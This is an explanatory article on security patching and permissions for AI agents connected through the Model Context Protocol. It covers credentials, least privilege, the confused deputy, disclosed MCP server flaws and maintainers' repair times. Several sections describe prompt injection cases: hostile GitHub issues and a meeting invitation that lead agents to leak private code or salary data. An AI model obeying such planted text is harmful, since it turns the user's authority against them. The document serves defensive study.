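# Security patching and permissions for AI agents connected to software tools and data

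## How AI agents reach tools and data, and how software is patched

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and making tool calls in a loop. A tool call is a request from the model that makes outside software read, change, send or run something, for example to search a mailbox or edit a file. The agent depends on frameworks, tool servers, libraries, databases and host machines that other people build and maintain. These systems have flaws, and they also hold credentials, which are the keys, tokens and passwords that let their holder use a service. Security patching means fixing known flaws in that software and installing the corrected versions. Permissions limit what an agent can do with the access it has.

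Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. By July 2026 its main software kits were getting close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026). That figure includes downloads by automated builds, so it reflects activity more than the number of users.

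### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to summarise a project's open issues. The project is on GitHub, a service that stores code in "repositories", each with a list of issues, which are bug reports and requests. The developer's message goes first to the host, the application on the screen, such as Microsoft's Visual Studio Code or Anthropic's Claude Desktop. The host passes the message to the model with a list of available tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of its inputs.

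The model cannot fetch the issues itself because it "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. Instead, it produces a structured request that names a tool and fills in the inputs, here a tool for listing issues and the name of the repository. The host's code then receives the request. Hosts often ask the user for approval at this point, but Visual Studio Code skips the prompt for tools that only read, according to a GitHub guide to its own MCP server. A few tools work differently. For instance, Anthropic runs web search on its own machines, and the developer's application mostly just receives the result.

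Under MCP, the host contacts GitHub through an MCP server. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a security assessment of MCP servers on the public internet, describes the host as the AI application, the client as the part of the host that maintains the connection to a server, and the server as the program that offers tools and carries out the calls. GitHub writes the server in this example, but anyone can write one, even for somebody else's service.

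The server turns the tool call into a request to GitHub's programming interface, attaches a credential and sends the request. GitHub checks the credential, looks up the issues and returns them. The server passes the list back through the client to the host, which adds it to the conversation for the model to read. The model may then request the comments on one issue, and the host repeats the process. The loop normally ends when the model writes its summary instead of another tool call.

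A summary of a few lines therefore depends on code from the host's maker, the model's developer, the server's author and GitHub, plus any libraries they each used. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes this separation as a security problem. The user who asked, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be distinct, and none of them necessarily has a view of the whole chain.

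### Local and remote servers

An MCP server can run on the user's own machine or elsewhere, and the choice affects what it can reach and who patches it. The host starts a local server as another program on the same computer and exchanges messages with it directly, without a network. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP's designers first had this arrangement in mind. Outsiders cannot connect to a local server. But as Padilla points out, it runs under the user's identity and can reach the user's files and settings, so a flaw in it can expose much more than the service it was meant to connect to. GitHub's instructions for its local server use Docker, which runs the program in a container. A container is a form of sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach.

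A remote server runs on a provider's machines and answers requests over the internet, usually for many users at once. The popular hosting platforms that Padilla lists do not add a login check themselves, so anyone who finds the server's address can call its tools unless the server's author adds one. By May 2026, the scanning company Censys had found more than 21,000 publicly reachable MCP endpoints.

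Remote servers are easier to keep patched than local ones. GitHub offers its server both ways, and according to its guide, users upgrade the local version by hand while GitHub patches the hosted one automatically. Railway's *Local vs remote MCP servers* describes a team of ten people with local copies who end up with ten slightly different versions. Railway sells hosting, so it has a stake in the comparison, but its point is correct. However, a flaw in a remote server affects everyone who uses it, and they have to wait for the operator to fix it.

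### Credentials and what they allow

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what they may do. Surapani and colleagues separate the two because they fail differently. An agent can present a valid token and still lack the user's authority for the action it is about to take. Web services use separate error codes for the two failures. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server returns 401 when the token is missing or invalid, and 403 when the token is valid but does not cover the operation.

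The simplest credential is an API key, a secret string that a service issues and that works for anyone who has it. GitHub's personal access tokens work similarly. According to *Managing your personal access tokens*, a token can do whatever its owner can do, within limits the owner sets when creating it. The owner can also create a token that never expires, unless an employer's policy forbids it. GitHub cannot tell from the token alone whether the owner or a model made a request.

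A delegated token, which applications usually obtain through a standard called OAuth, saves the user from copying secrets around. The client first contacts the MCP server without a token and receives a 401 (unauthorized) response that includes where to find the authorization server. The user signs in to that server in a browser window and consents, so the agent never handles the password. The authorization server then issues a token, which the client attaches to every later request.

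A service account belongs to a program rather than a person, so it suits an agent that runs overnight with nobody present to consent. MCP has an extension for this kind of machine-to-machine login. GitHub recommends GitHub Apps, a comparable mechanism, for organisations and long-lived integrations.

MCP leaves a lot to whoever builds the server, and even authorization is optional. Local servers read their credentials from settings on the machine. Remote servers that follow the OAuth rules must refuse tokens issued for any other service. However, the specification does not cover how an MCP server logs in to the service behind it (Stack Overflow, 2026). A server could therefore require each user to sign in securely, then use one powerful key to reach that service for all of them.

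A credential's scope is the set of operations and resources it allows, and it can be broader than a task requires. GitHub (2026) lists the required scopes for each tool in the June 2026 release of its server. Listing issues requires the "repo" scope, and so does merging a pull request, which means accepting a proposed change into the project's code. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* defines "repo" as full access to public and private repositories, including reading and writing code. A token created with that scope so that an agent could summarise issues would also let the agent change the software.

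GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens can let a program read the issues of a single repository and nothing else in that project. This is much closer to least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its job requires. But one token cannot cover several organisations, and it cannot be used to contribute to a public project where its owner is not a member. People with those needs use the older kind.

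Server settings can further restrict which tools an agent can use. GitHub's server has a read-only mode that removes every tool that writes. GitHub (2026) announced in January that the server also hides tools that an older token's scopes don't cover. With a fine-grained token, it shows those tools too, and GitHub's API rejects any request the token doesn't allow. Hiding a tool limits what the model can do through that server, but the token keeps its full scope, so anyone who stole it could use all of its permissions elsewhere.

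Scopes can also grow during use. Under the MCP specification, a client that receives a 403 from a server should request a new token that combines the old scopes with the newly required ones. If the server gives no guidance on scopes at the first login, the client should request every scope the server advertises. That list is meant to be minimal, but a careless server author can make it long.

### Prompt injection

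Prompt injection occurs when an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as instructions. On a public project, a stranger can write an issue, which the model reads in the same stream of text as the developer's request. If the stranger's issue contains other instructions and the agent follows them, every login check still passes because the credential is genuine. Surapani and colleagues therefore class prompt injection as a way around authorization and a version of the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it.

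This weakness is hard to remove because it is useful for an agent to change its task based on what it reads. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the example of an agent that is summarising one issue, finds that it depends on another, and decides to summarise both. They distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents have trouble establishing where an instruction came from. Training can make a model less likely to obey a hostile issue, but they stress that this guarantee is statistical.

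### From discovery to installation

Ordinary software flaws are easier to fix because a programmer can correct the code. A patch is a software change that removes a known flaw, and it protects a system only after someone installs it there. GitHub's server, for example, relies on a separate library to handle MCP messages. GitHub (2025) moved the server from one such library to the official MCP kit for the Go programming language.

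A researcher who finds a flaw in that kit usually tells the maintainers privately and agrees with them on a period of silence, so that they can write a fix before attackers learn of the problem. Padilla allowed 90 days when reporting 68 flaws in live MCP servers. By the time of the paper, 19 of the advisories were public and 49 were still under embargo. Padilla found no standard channel for private reports among MCP servers, many of which have a single author.

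The maintainers then release a corrected version and publish an advisory, ideally on the same day. GitHub's engineers have to adopt the corrected library, test it and release a new version of their server. A developer who runs the server locally then has to fetch that version and restart the server. Any of these steps can be delayed, and the person left exposed may never have heard of the library.

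| Where the flaw is | Who writes the fix | Who installs it |
|---|---|---|
| Host application | Its maker | The user, or an automatic update |
| Local MCP server | The server's author | The user or their employer |
| Remote MCP server | The server's author | The operator |
| Library inside an MCP server | The library's maintainers | The server's author, then whoever runs the server |
| GitHub itself | GitHub | GitHub, or a customer that runs its own copy |

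Publishing a fix can increase the risk for anyone who has not installed it, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new and find the flaw. Tenable, which sells tools for managing software flaws, warns that AI is shortening the time between a flaw's disclosure and a working attack.

Changes to the protocol also spread in stages. The July 2026 revision of MCP requires clients to check which authorization server sent a login response. This fixes a flaw that could let a client confuse one server with another. Four official software kits supported the revision on the day of release. An application gains the protection when its developers adopt the new version and its users update.

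### Public records of flaws

Defenders keep track of known software flaws through a public catalogue, in which each numbered entry is called a CVE. The non-profit MITRE runs the catalogue and the US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors it. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) describes a near-collapse in 2025, when the federal contract was about to expire. CISA disputes this and calls it a contract administration issue that was resolved without interruption. Brumfield's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that the two organisations have since renegotiated the contract to remove the looming expiry.

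A CVE entry is of limited use until someone adds details such as severity and affected products. The US standards agency NIST does this in its National Vulnerability Database, but it has had a backlog since early 2024. In 2026 it gave up on clearing the backlog, moved backlogged entries from before March of that year into a category called "Not Scheduled", and began prioritizing the highest-risk flaws (NIST, 2026). A flaw in a little-known agent tool could well have a CVE number but no analysis.

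CISA's other list, the KEV catalogue, is much shorter and holds flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. CISA set it up in 2021 with an order that federal agencies fix the listed flaws by set dates, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. On June 10, CISA (2026) issued a new directive that ties the deadline to the risk. Agencies get as little as three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and may defer fixing the least dangerous.

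The KEV catalogue also shows how long flaws can remain a problem after a fix is available. On August 26, 2026, CISA added a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a widely used network product, that the vendor had patched on June 30, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Two other flaws added that day dated from 2015. Organisations fully fixed 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, according to Tenable, which cites Verizon's annual breach report. The rate for other flaws is unlikely to be higher, since the catalogue lists flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

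Patching and limited permissions only partly make up for each other's absence. If a developer installs every update on the day it appears but gives the agent a token that can merge code, one hostile issue may be enough to change the software. If the token can only read issues but the agent uses an old local server, a flaw in that server can give an outsider control of the laptop. Assessing an agent therefore means checking both whether the surrounding software is sound and how much the agent can do if something goes wrong.

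## Why security theory says an agent's authority should be narrow

The case for giving agents little access rests on ideas much older than agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for shared computers. Two of them, least privilege and complete mediation, come up often in work on agents.

Saltzer and Schroeder apply least privilege to users as well as programs. In their airline example, a reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, and a boarding agent can also print the passenger lists for his own flights. The clerk doesn't need those lists to do his job, so the airline can withhold them. Least privilege mainly limits the damage an accident or error can do. It also gives investigators fewer programs to check when someone misuses a privilege, because few programs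 had it.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, which requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that reuse an earlier approval to save time, because the authority behind it may have changed since. Agent software often takes a similar shortcut. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on trimming agents' tool permissions, reports that mainstream implementations grant authorization once per session and expose every connected tool to the model. The service that receives each call may still check the token, but that check covers what the token allows, not what the task needs.

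### The confused deputy

Checking every request does little good if the system checks the wrong party's authority. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write files there. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

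The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, but it could not specify to the operating system which one it was using. Hardy points out that the code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the engineers added the permission. An agent's owner can make the same mistake by connecting one more tool.

The engineers tried to fix the problem by adding a command for switching between the two authorities, but then found that some programs needed more than two. Each rule that allowed more file access created security problems in previously secure programs, and each restriction broke programs that legitimately needed the access.

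Hardy's answer was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user who had no capability for the billing file could not get the compiler to write there. Hardy worked for Key Logic, which had built an operating system on this design, but his argument doesn't depend on the product.

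### Four parties to one request

Hardy's compiler did a fixed job, but an agent's job changes from one request to the next, and the user, the model, the credential holder and the service may all be separate. This makes both of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles harder to apply.

To apply least privilege, somebody has to know what the job is. A phone app's developer knows this and can declare permissions for a reviewer to compare with the code. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no such developer and no fixed code, only a request in ordinary language. In their example, a browser agent has to comment on one issue in GitLab, a service similar to GitHub, to report that some work is done. The right policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but touch nothing else in the user's session, and nobody could have written that policy before the user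 typed the request.

Complete mediation requires deciding where to check each request. The service that receives the request can firmly control what happens, but it often receives only a valid credential, with no information about the task. A check close to the model can use more information about the task, but software may be able to bypass it by calling the tool another way. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks at several points. Browser agents make this harder because they act through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can't distinguish posting a comment from deleting a project.

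### The principal hierarchy

Surapani and colleagues propose a "principal hierarchy" to track who is responsible for what. A principal is any party whose authority or accountability matters to a tool call. The hierarchy has five layers, which fit the earlier example of a developer who wants a summary of a project's issues.

| Layer | Principal | In the issue-summary example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human user | The developer who asks for the summary |
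| 1 | Operator | The organisation that sets up the assistant and its tools |
| 2 | Main agent | The model that plans the work and chooses tool calls |
| 3 | Sub-agents | Any helper agents that the main agent starts |
| 4 | Tool endpoint | GitHub's programming interface |

Legitimate authority starts with the human user and should never grow when one agent delegates to another. If the main agent starts a helper to summarize some text, the helper shouldn't inherit the right to change code.

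The layers describe authority, but information can take a different path, so Surapani and colleagues use two graphs. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The provenance graph records where each piece of information came from and where it can go. Before allowing a tool call, the system should use both to check whether the user delegated the action and whether the text that prompted it came from a source authorized to request it. GitHub appears in both graphs because it carries out the agent's requests and supplies issues that strangers wrote.

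This is why they treat prompt injection as a bypass of authorization. The developer has authorized the agent to read an issue, but not to follow instructions in it. If the agent follows them, it uses authority that belongs to Layer 0 to carry out a stranger's instructions from Layer 4. The damage then depends much more on what the agent could do at that moment than on how cleverly the attacker wrote. Even a perfect detector of hostile text would not show whether anyone had authorized the action.

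In their imaginary case, a user asks an agent for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The agent obeys and tries to look up the salary. A policy check, a test outside the model that allows or blocks each tool call, blocks this one because the user delegated only calendar reading and because the request came from untrusted text. Tracing a request back to its source text is difficult in practice, but the narrow delegation alone would have stopped this attack, even if the check could not detect that the invitation was hostile.

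Hardy's remedy only partly carries over to agents. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy but may never fully fix a language model, because the model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C calls such models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what the surrounding system can do. David C also cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent that reads a stranger's issue could then do only what the stranger could do. Capabilities would still help, since a model can misuse only the authority it has.

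### One token, several tasks

In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) count the tools available to the agent in the GitHub example. If the developer gives the agent an older-style token with the broad "repo" scope, it can use about 40 tools through GitHub's MCP server, including 16 that can write, in every repository the developer can access. To summarise one repository's open issues, it needs only two read-only tools in that repository. A stranger can exploit the unneeded tools by posting an issue with instructions that the agent follows, as a reported leak of private repositories showed.

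A fine-grained token that could only read the one repository would have prevented that attack. But if the developer next asks the agent to fix a failing build, the agent has to change code, which that token doesn't allow. The task after that may involve another repository. The developer could create a new token each time, but it is easier to create one that covers everything the agent might need, and that brings back the original problem.

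Changing the permissions partway through a conversation is also risky. In the GitLab example from Christodorescu and colleagues, the user next asks the agent to summarise the issue it has just commented on. The safe option is to erase the agent's context and work out a new policy from the new request, but the agent loses what it has learned. If the agent keeps its context, the system has to work out new permissions while a stranger's text may still be influencing the model. Saltzer and Schroeder had already described changing authority in a running system as a severe complication.

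### Dangerous combinations of access

Some kinds of access are much more dangerous together than apart. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) concerns three properties of an agent:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

Without human supervision or another reliable check, an agent should have no more than two of these three abilities in one session: reading text from strangers, accessing private data, and sending data out. If it has all three, a stranger can write text that makes the agent retrieve private data and send it out.

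An email assistant has all three properties if it can read incoming mail, search the whole inbox and send replies. Its designer could let it read only mail from trusted senders, or have the user approve each message before it goes out. Meta also describes a version with no access to sensitive data, such as one that runs in a test environment, though that wouldn't be much use for managing a real inbox.

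Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. An agent can satisfy the rule and still do harm. For example, an agent that reads issues filed by strangers and can edit a public repository has no private data to leak, but a hostile issue could lead it to sabotage the code. The rule covers this case only if the owner classifies the repository as a sensitive system.

Combining information can also cause harm without an attacker. Surapani and colleagues describe a personal assistant with access to a calendar, location data, email and contacts that could infer relationships no single source disclosed. Of the seven requirements they propose for agent authorization, existing mechanisms do worst at limiting this kind of inference. None of the mechanisms they reviewed limits the total use of information to what the original task needs.

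With several agents, permissions can combine across all of them. One agent might have no access to payroll data but be able to approve another agent's request for it. A review that looks at each agent's permissions separately could miss this. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such links. The model considers two agents if one can write to a resource that the other reads, or if they can communicate directly. It then measures how far apart their permissions are in the organisation's hierarchy. The basic distance between two different resources is

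2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both. If they have only the company as a whole in common, D is 0 and the distance is 1/2. If they are in the same department, one level down, the distance is 1/8. Sensitive resources can as much as double the figure. When the largest distance between the two agents' relevant permissions reaches a threshold that the organisation has chosen, the model links the agents. An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes the permissions of every agent it can reach through such links. Parisel illustrates the method on a made-up organisation. A link means that a combination deserves review, and it is not evidence that anyone has used it.

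### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege" to handle the developer's next task. The agent starts with a small baseline of access and can temporarily get more, within a boundary set by its owner. The extra access uses up a budget that slowly refills. A credential issuer outside the model enforces the limits, and access returns to the baseline when the extra access expires or the budget runs out.

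Showing the model how much authority each option requires also lets it choose a less powerful tool or return access early. It may need this prompting, since *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents in simulated tasks sometimes chose more powerful tools even when weaker ones would do.

The cost depends on how powerful the borrowed access is and how close the session is to a forbidden combination. In their illustration, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The issuer adds up the weights of everything the agent has borrowed and multiplies the total by

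s = 1/(1 − p)

where p is the share of the forbidden combination that the session has, counting the access under request. For Meta's three properties, one of the three makes p equal to 1/3 and s equal to 1.5. With two, p is 2/3 and s is 3. With all three, the formula would divide by zero, but the issuer refuses the third property before it calculates a cost.

In the failing build example, the baseline lets the agent read public issues, so the session already has untrusted input. Borrowing read access to the public repository's code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access adds the second property, because the agent can now change something public. The multiplier then rises from 1.5 to 3 for everything borrowed, so read access alone now uses 3 units a minute, and reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12.

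An agent can save budget by first borrowing only read access and reading the code for six minutes to diagnose the fault. It then borrows write access for another six minutes, pushes the fix and returns both. This uses 93 units, including a small surcharge for the second request. Borrowing both kinds of access for 20 minutes at the start would use 240.

Parkinson and colleagues also simulate an attack in which a hostile issue contains instructions for the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to one private repository after another. Each request adds to the surcharge on the next, and after eight repositories the agent has too little budget left for a ninth. When the agent tries to publish the code, the issuer refuses, because the session would then have all three properties. The issuer still refuses after the loans end, because the private code may remain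 in the model's context. Each property therefore stays with the session until the session ends.

The refusal to publish prevents the leak in this simulation. The budget only limits how much private code the agent can hold and for how long, and a leak can take seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend that owners forbid irreversible actions or require approval for each one.

These protections work only if every route by which the agent can act goes through the issuer, which is again the principle of complete mediation. A tool server with its own powerful key would break that condition, because the issuer can't count access it didn't grant. The labels must also be correct, because if someone wrongly labels a tool as having no outside channel, the issuer may allow the combination it was supposed to prevent.

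Nobody has yet tested the full design. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers in their simulation to make the behaviour easy to see, and they call the design's effectiveness an open research question. Some evidence supports one part of it. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that agents chose needlessly powerful tools less readily when they could see each tool's privilege. That is encouraging, but the full design also has to run a budget and enforce a ceiling.

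### The cost of narrow access

The main argument against narrow access is that it gets in the way of useful work. Agents are useful partly because they can handle tasks that nobody planned for, and more access often helps them do so. Under the elastic design, for example, an agent that has read public issues and private code can't copy any of that code into a public repository, even if the developer wants it to. The owner has to approve an exception, or a trusted process has to clean the material and pass it to a separate session. An attacker could also use up the budget to stop the agent from doing legitimate work. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

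Some of the strictness may be unnecessary. Untrusted text and private data should count for the rest of the session because both remain in the model's context. But an outside channel can't send anything once it is closed. Meta's rule allows an agent to browse the web and then read internal data if it permanently gives up outside communication before reading the data. The issuer in Parkinson and colleagues' design, as they define it, would refuse that switch.

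Human approval is the usual way to allow exceptions, but it has drawbacks. Meta notes that it suits background processes badly because stopping to ask someone may be disruptive or ineffective. People may also approve requests just to get on with their work. Similar concerns led Saltzer and Schroeder to include ease of use among their eight principles, so that people would routinely apply protections correctly. Surapani and colleagues expect developers to bypass the approved way of connecting an agent if it is too much trouble.

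Having a model write a narrow policy for each request would save people effort, but the model would then help set its own limits, and a manipulated prompt could lead it to set loose ones. Surapani and colleagues suggest that users review the proposed scope, or that organisations approve templates for common tasks in advance. Templates would be easier to verify but would again leave out unusual tasks.

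How much access to give up therefore depends partly on how often attacks succeed and how much legitimate work the limits block. Theory can't supply either number. It can prove that a system never allows a forbidden combination under certain conditions, but only testing can show whether a real system meets those conditions and whether people can get their work done with it. Surapani and colleagues complain that studies almost always leave out how often a mechanism refuses legitimate tasks, even though one that refused everything would get a perfect score for stopping attacks. Saltzer and Schroeder themselves offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and regarded a violation as a sign of possible trouble and a reason to review the design carefully.

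## What disclosed flaws in agent software show about patching

Public records of flaws give some indication of how quickly people repair agent software. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied 53 flaws in 45 MCP servers, including what went wrong, how the maintainers responded and how much code had to change.

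In February 2026 the researchers searched the National Vulnerability Database for "MCP" and got 116 entries. Two of them kept the 35 that directly concerned open-source MCP servers. They also searched the security advisories and issue lists of 100 popular server projects on GitHub. The 25 advisories overlapped with the database entries, but the 147 issues yielded another 18 flaws. The 45 servers are therefore not a subset of those 100 projects, and the study can't show what share of all MCP servers has a flaw.

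In 43 of the 53 cases (81%), outside input reached a sensitive operation without an adequate check. Researchers call these flaws "taint-style" after the practice of tracing untrusted, or tainted, input through a program. Twenty-seven were command injection, in which a program puts outside text into an operating-system command and the text changes what the command does. Nine were path traversal, in which a file path leads out of the folder the program should stay in. The other seven let input trigger unwanted network requests or alter a database query or program code. Of the ten flaws that were not taint-style, six allowed unauthorized access and four allowed DNS rebinding, which lets a malicious web page reach a server on the visitor's own machine.

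He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, found a similar pattern in a smaller dataset. They trace 18 of their 24 flaws, or 75%, to poor input checking. Fourteen of the 24 are rated critical and seven high, or 87.5% together. The researchers advise caution about that figure because the sample is small and depends on what people disclosed. People may also be more likely to report a serious flaw than a minor one.

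### Why one study kept 35 entries and the other 24

The two teams ran nearly the same search. He and colleagues found 119 records in the CVE catalogue, three more than Shi and colleagues found in the National Vulnerability Database. Most had nothing to do with AI, since "MCP" is also an abbreviation in chip packaging, industrial control and healthcare. He and colleagues removed duplicates and reserved or rejected entries, which left 108. They then dropped 72 whose descriptions did not mention MCP in an AI context, leaving 36, almost the same number as Shi and colleagues kept.

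He and colleagues then dropped eight records that mentioned MCP only in passing and four that were incomplete or unconfirmed, leaving 24.

These rules do not explain the whole difference, because the teams also counted different things. Shi and colleagues looked only for flaws in servers. Of the 24 flaws that He and colleagues counted, 11 are in servers, eight in clients and five in software kits. Even if all 12 of their late exclusions were server flaws, their server total would be 23, compared with 35 for Shi and colleagues. If the two searches returned much the same records, He and colleagues must have labelled at least 12 more of them differently or dropped them earlier. Orval, a tool that generates code, shows how labels can differ. Its flaw was in the part that generates MCP servers, but He and colleagues classify it as a client.

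A company that searches the catalogue for flaws in its own agent software can't rely on the keyword either, and two careful people doing the search may end up with different lists.

### Why an old kind of bug matters more with agents

Programmers have long known how to prevent command injection and path traversal. In a detailed examination of six serious flaws, He and colleagues found that none required a new attack technique. However, the source of the input and what the vulnerable program can reach have changed.

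In an ordinary application, programmers largely decide in advance which function runs next and where its input comes from. In an agent, the model selects functions as it works and writes their inputs itself, partly from text it has just read. An attacker can therefore use prompt injection to influence what an MCP server receives without connecting to it. In Shi and colleagues' data, 40 of the 53 flaws take effect when the agent calls a tool, and the other 13 when the server registers its tools.

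The server may also have far more access than the task needs. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can chain several tool calls, so a flaw in one tool can lead to damage through another.

Anthropic's own MCP server for Git, a widely used program for tracking changes to code, had both kinds of flaw. Until a release in December 2025, the server passed some inputs to Git commands without checking them. An attacker who influenced those inputs through prompt injection could run other commands with the server's access, which typically included the developer's files and credentials. A setting was also supposed to confine the server to one repository, but the server did not properly check the paths it received, so a request could reach other repositories. Because a bug like this can remove a limit the owner has set, software that enforces permissions needs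 patching too.

This was one of the MCP project's reference servers. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for that collection describes the servers as educational examples that are not ready for production use, and the project does not accept vulnerability reports for them. Anthropic fixed the flaws anyway. People do run example code, and they may not know that it isn't meant for real work.

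Attackers can exploit many server flaws without going through a model, by sending harmful input directly to any vulnerable server they can reach. Better model training and the warnings in tool descriptions that Shi and colleagues propose can't stop these direct attacks, so the server's code still has to change.

### How maintainers responded

Shi and colleagues sorted the maintainers' responses into four groups.

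| Maintainers' response | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mitigated as a high priority | 33 |
| Mitigated as a low priority | 8 |
| Replied but did not mitigate | 9 |
| Did not respond | 3 |

Maintainers mitigated 41 of the 53 flaws and did not mitigate the other 12. Shi and colleagues say "mitigated" because a code change does not always remove the flaw, and four of the 41 remained exploitable. In total, 16 flaws (30%) had no working repair.

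Markdownify, a server that converts web pages into a simple text format, shows how a patch can be incomplete. Its tool would fetch almost any address it received, including addresses on the server's private network that outsiders should not reach. A contributor added a check for private addresses, taken from another project. A user then pointed out that the check was minimal and that anyone could bypass it in the same ways as the original.

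The average repair changed 203.6 lines of code in 5.5 functions and 3.3 files. A few large rewrites could account for much of that average, but many repairs probably took more than one extra line. In 19 cases the maintainers reimplemented the operation more securely, in 17 they cleaned up the input before using it, in three they removed the feature, and in two they isolated it. Removing the feature is the surest of these repairs, though users may have needed it.

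Repaired flaws took an average of 37.3 days to fix. Shi and colleagues count from the time a flaw becomes public, when the fix should ideally be ready. Attackers could therefore read about the average repaired flaw for more than five weeks before the maintainers changed the code. The 90 days Padilla allowed the maintainers of MCP servers are not directly comparable, because Padilla reported those flaws privately.

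The average also leaves out the flaws that maintainers had not repaired, which had been public for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended. If maintainers had repaired all 12 on that day, the average for all 53 flaws would be

(41 × 37.3 + 12 × 92.3) / 53 ≈ 50 days.

The real average must be higher unless they did so.

Projects backed by large companies can also be slow to respond. OX Security, which sells software security tools, describes one case in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*. It reported a serious flaw to LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI workflows, on January 11, 2026, and tried several times to contact the maintainers. They acknowledged it directly on March 18, 66 days after the first report.

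The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project has a procedure to prevent some delays between fixes for its different software kits. Under its *Security Policy* for the specification and kits, maintainers who receive a report check whether the other official kits have the same flaw, then coordinate so that the fixes and advisories can come out together. Otherwise, an advisory for one kit could point attackers to the same flaw in another.

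### What the records leave out

Both studies stopped collecting data in February 2026. They cover only 53 and 24 flaws, so a few cases can noticeably change the percentages. They also include only publicly reported flaws, so bugs that maintainers found and quietly fixed are missing from both datasets.

Kumar and colleagues ran automated code analysis on 222 MCP servers written in Python and found at least one security weakness in 191 of them, or 86%. Such analysis can flag code that nobody could exploit in practice, so 86% may overestimate the share of vulnerable servers. Counts of reported flaws are probably too low, since they depend on someone having looked for flaws.

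The repair times end when a maintainer changes the project's code, and neither study measured how many users installed the corrected version. He et al. describe a flaw in the official MCP kit for the TypeScript programming language, which initially left protection against DNS rebinding turned off. Version 1.24.0 turned it on, but only for projects that adopted that version. The 37.3 days therefore cover only the first part of a user's exposure.

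The records can also be unclear about which version to install. For another flaw in the same kit, He and colleagues list version 1.25.1 as both the last vulnerable version and the fixed one. They relied on the vendors' descriptions of the patches and did not independently check that the patches worked. They also couldn't examine timing closely, because 20 of their 24 records gave only the year of disclosure.

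### The dispute over MCP's local transport

Somebody has to accept responsibility for a flaw before anyone can patch it. In 2026, OX Security and Anthropic disagreed about who was responsible for the way MCP starts local servers.

A host starts a local server with a command that launches the server program. The official kits have a function that takes this command and runs it on the machine. The host and server then communicate through the program's standard input and output, an arrangement known as "stdio". The function does not check whether the command launches an MCP server. If the command launches a different program, the host gets an error, but that program has already run.

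This is safe enough if a trusted person writes the command. However, some agent platforms let users add MCP servers through a web page and pass whatever the users enter to this function. Anyone who can use the page can then run programs on the platform's machine (remote code execution), which can expose the platform's data and credentials.

In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* presented this as a design flaw in MCP. The researchers ran commands on six live platforms and sent more than 30 reports to individual projects. Their main argument is that developers inherit the behaviour from Anthropic's kits without realising it. One change to the kits could protect all the projects that depend on them, while repairing each project separately would take much longer.

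OX's best evidence comes from developers who tried to protect themselves. Flowise, a tool for building agents, allowed only certain commands and removed special characters from the input, but the researchers got through by misusing one of the permitted programs. They used the same weakness to get past a similar list of allowed commands in Upsonic, another agent framework.

OX suggested that developers could give users a fixed set of commands to choose from. Alternatively, the kits could refuse arbitrary commands unless a developer turned on a setting with a clear warning in its name. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads the research team, told bdtechtalks that such a change need not make the protocol less useful (*The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*).

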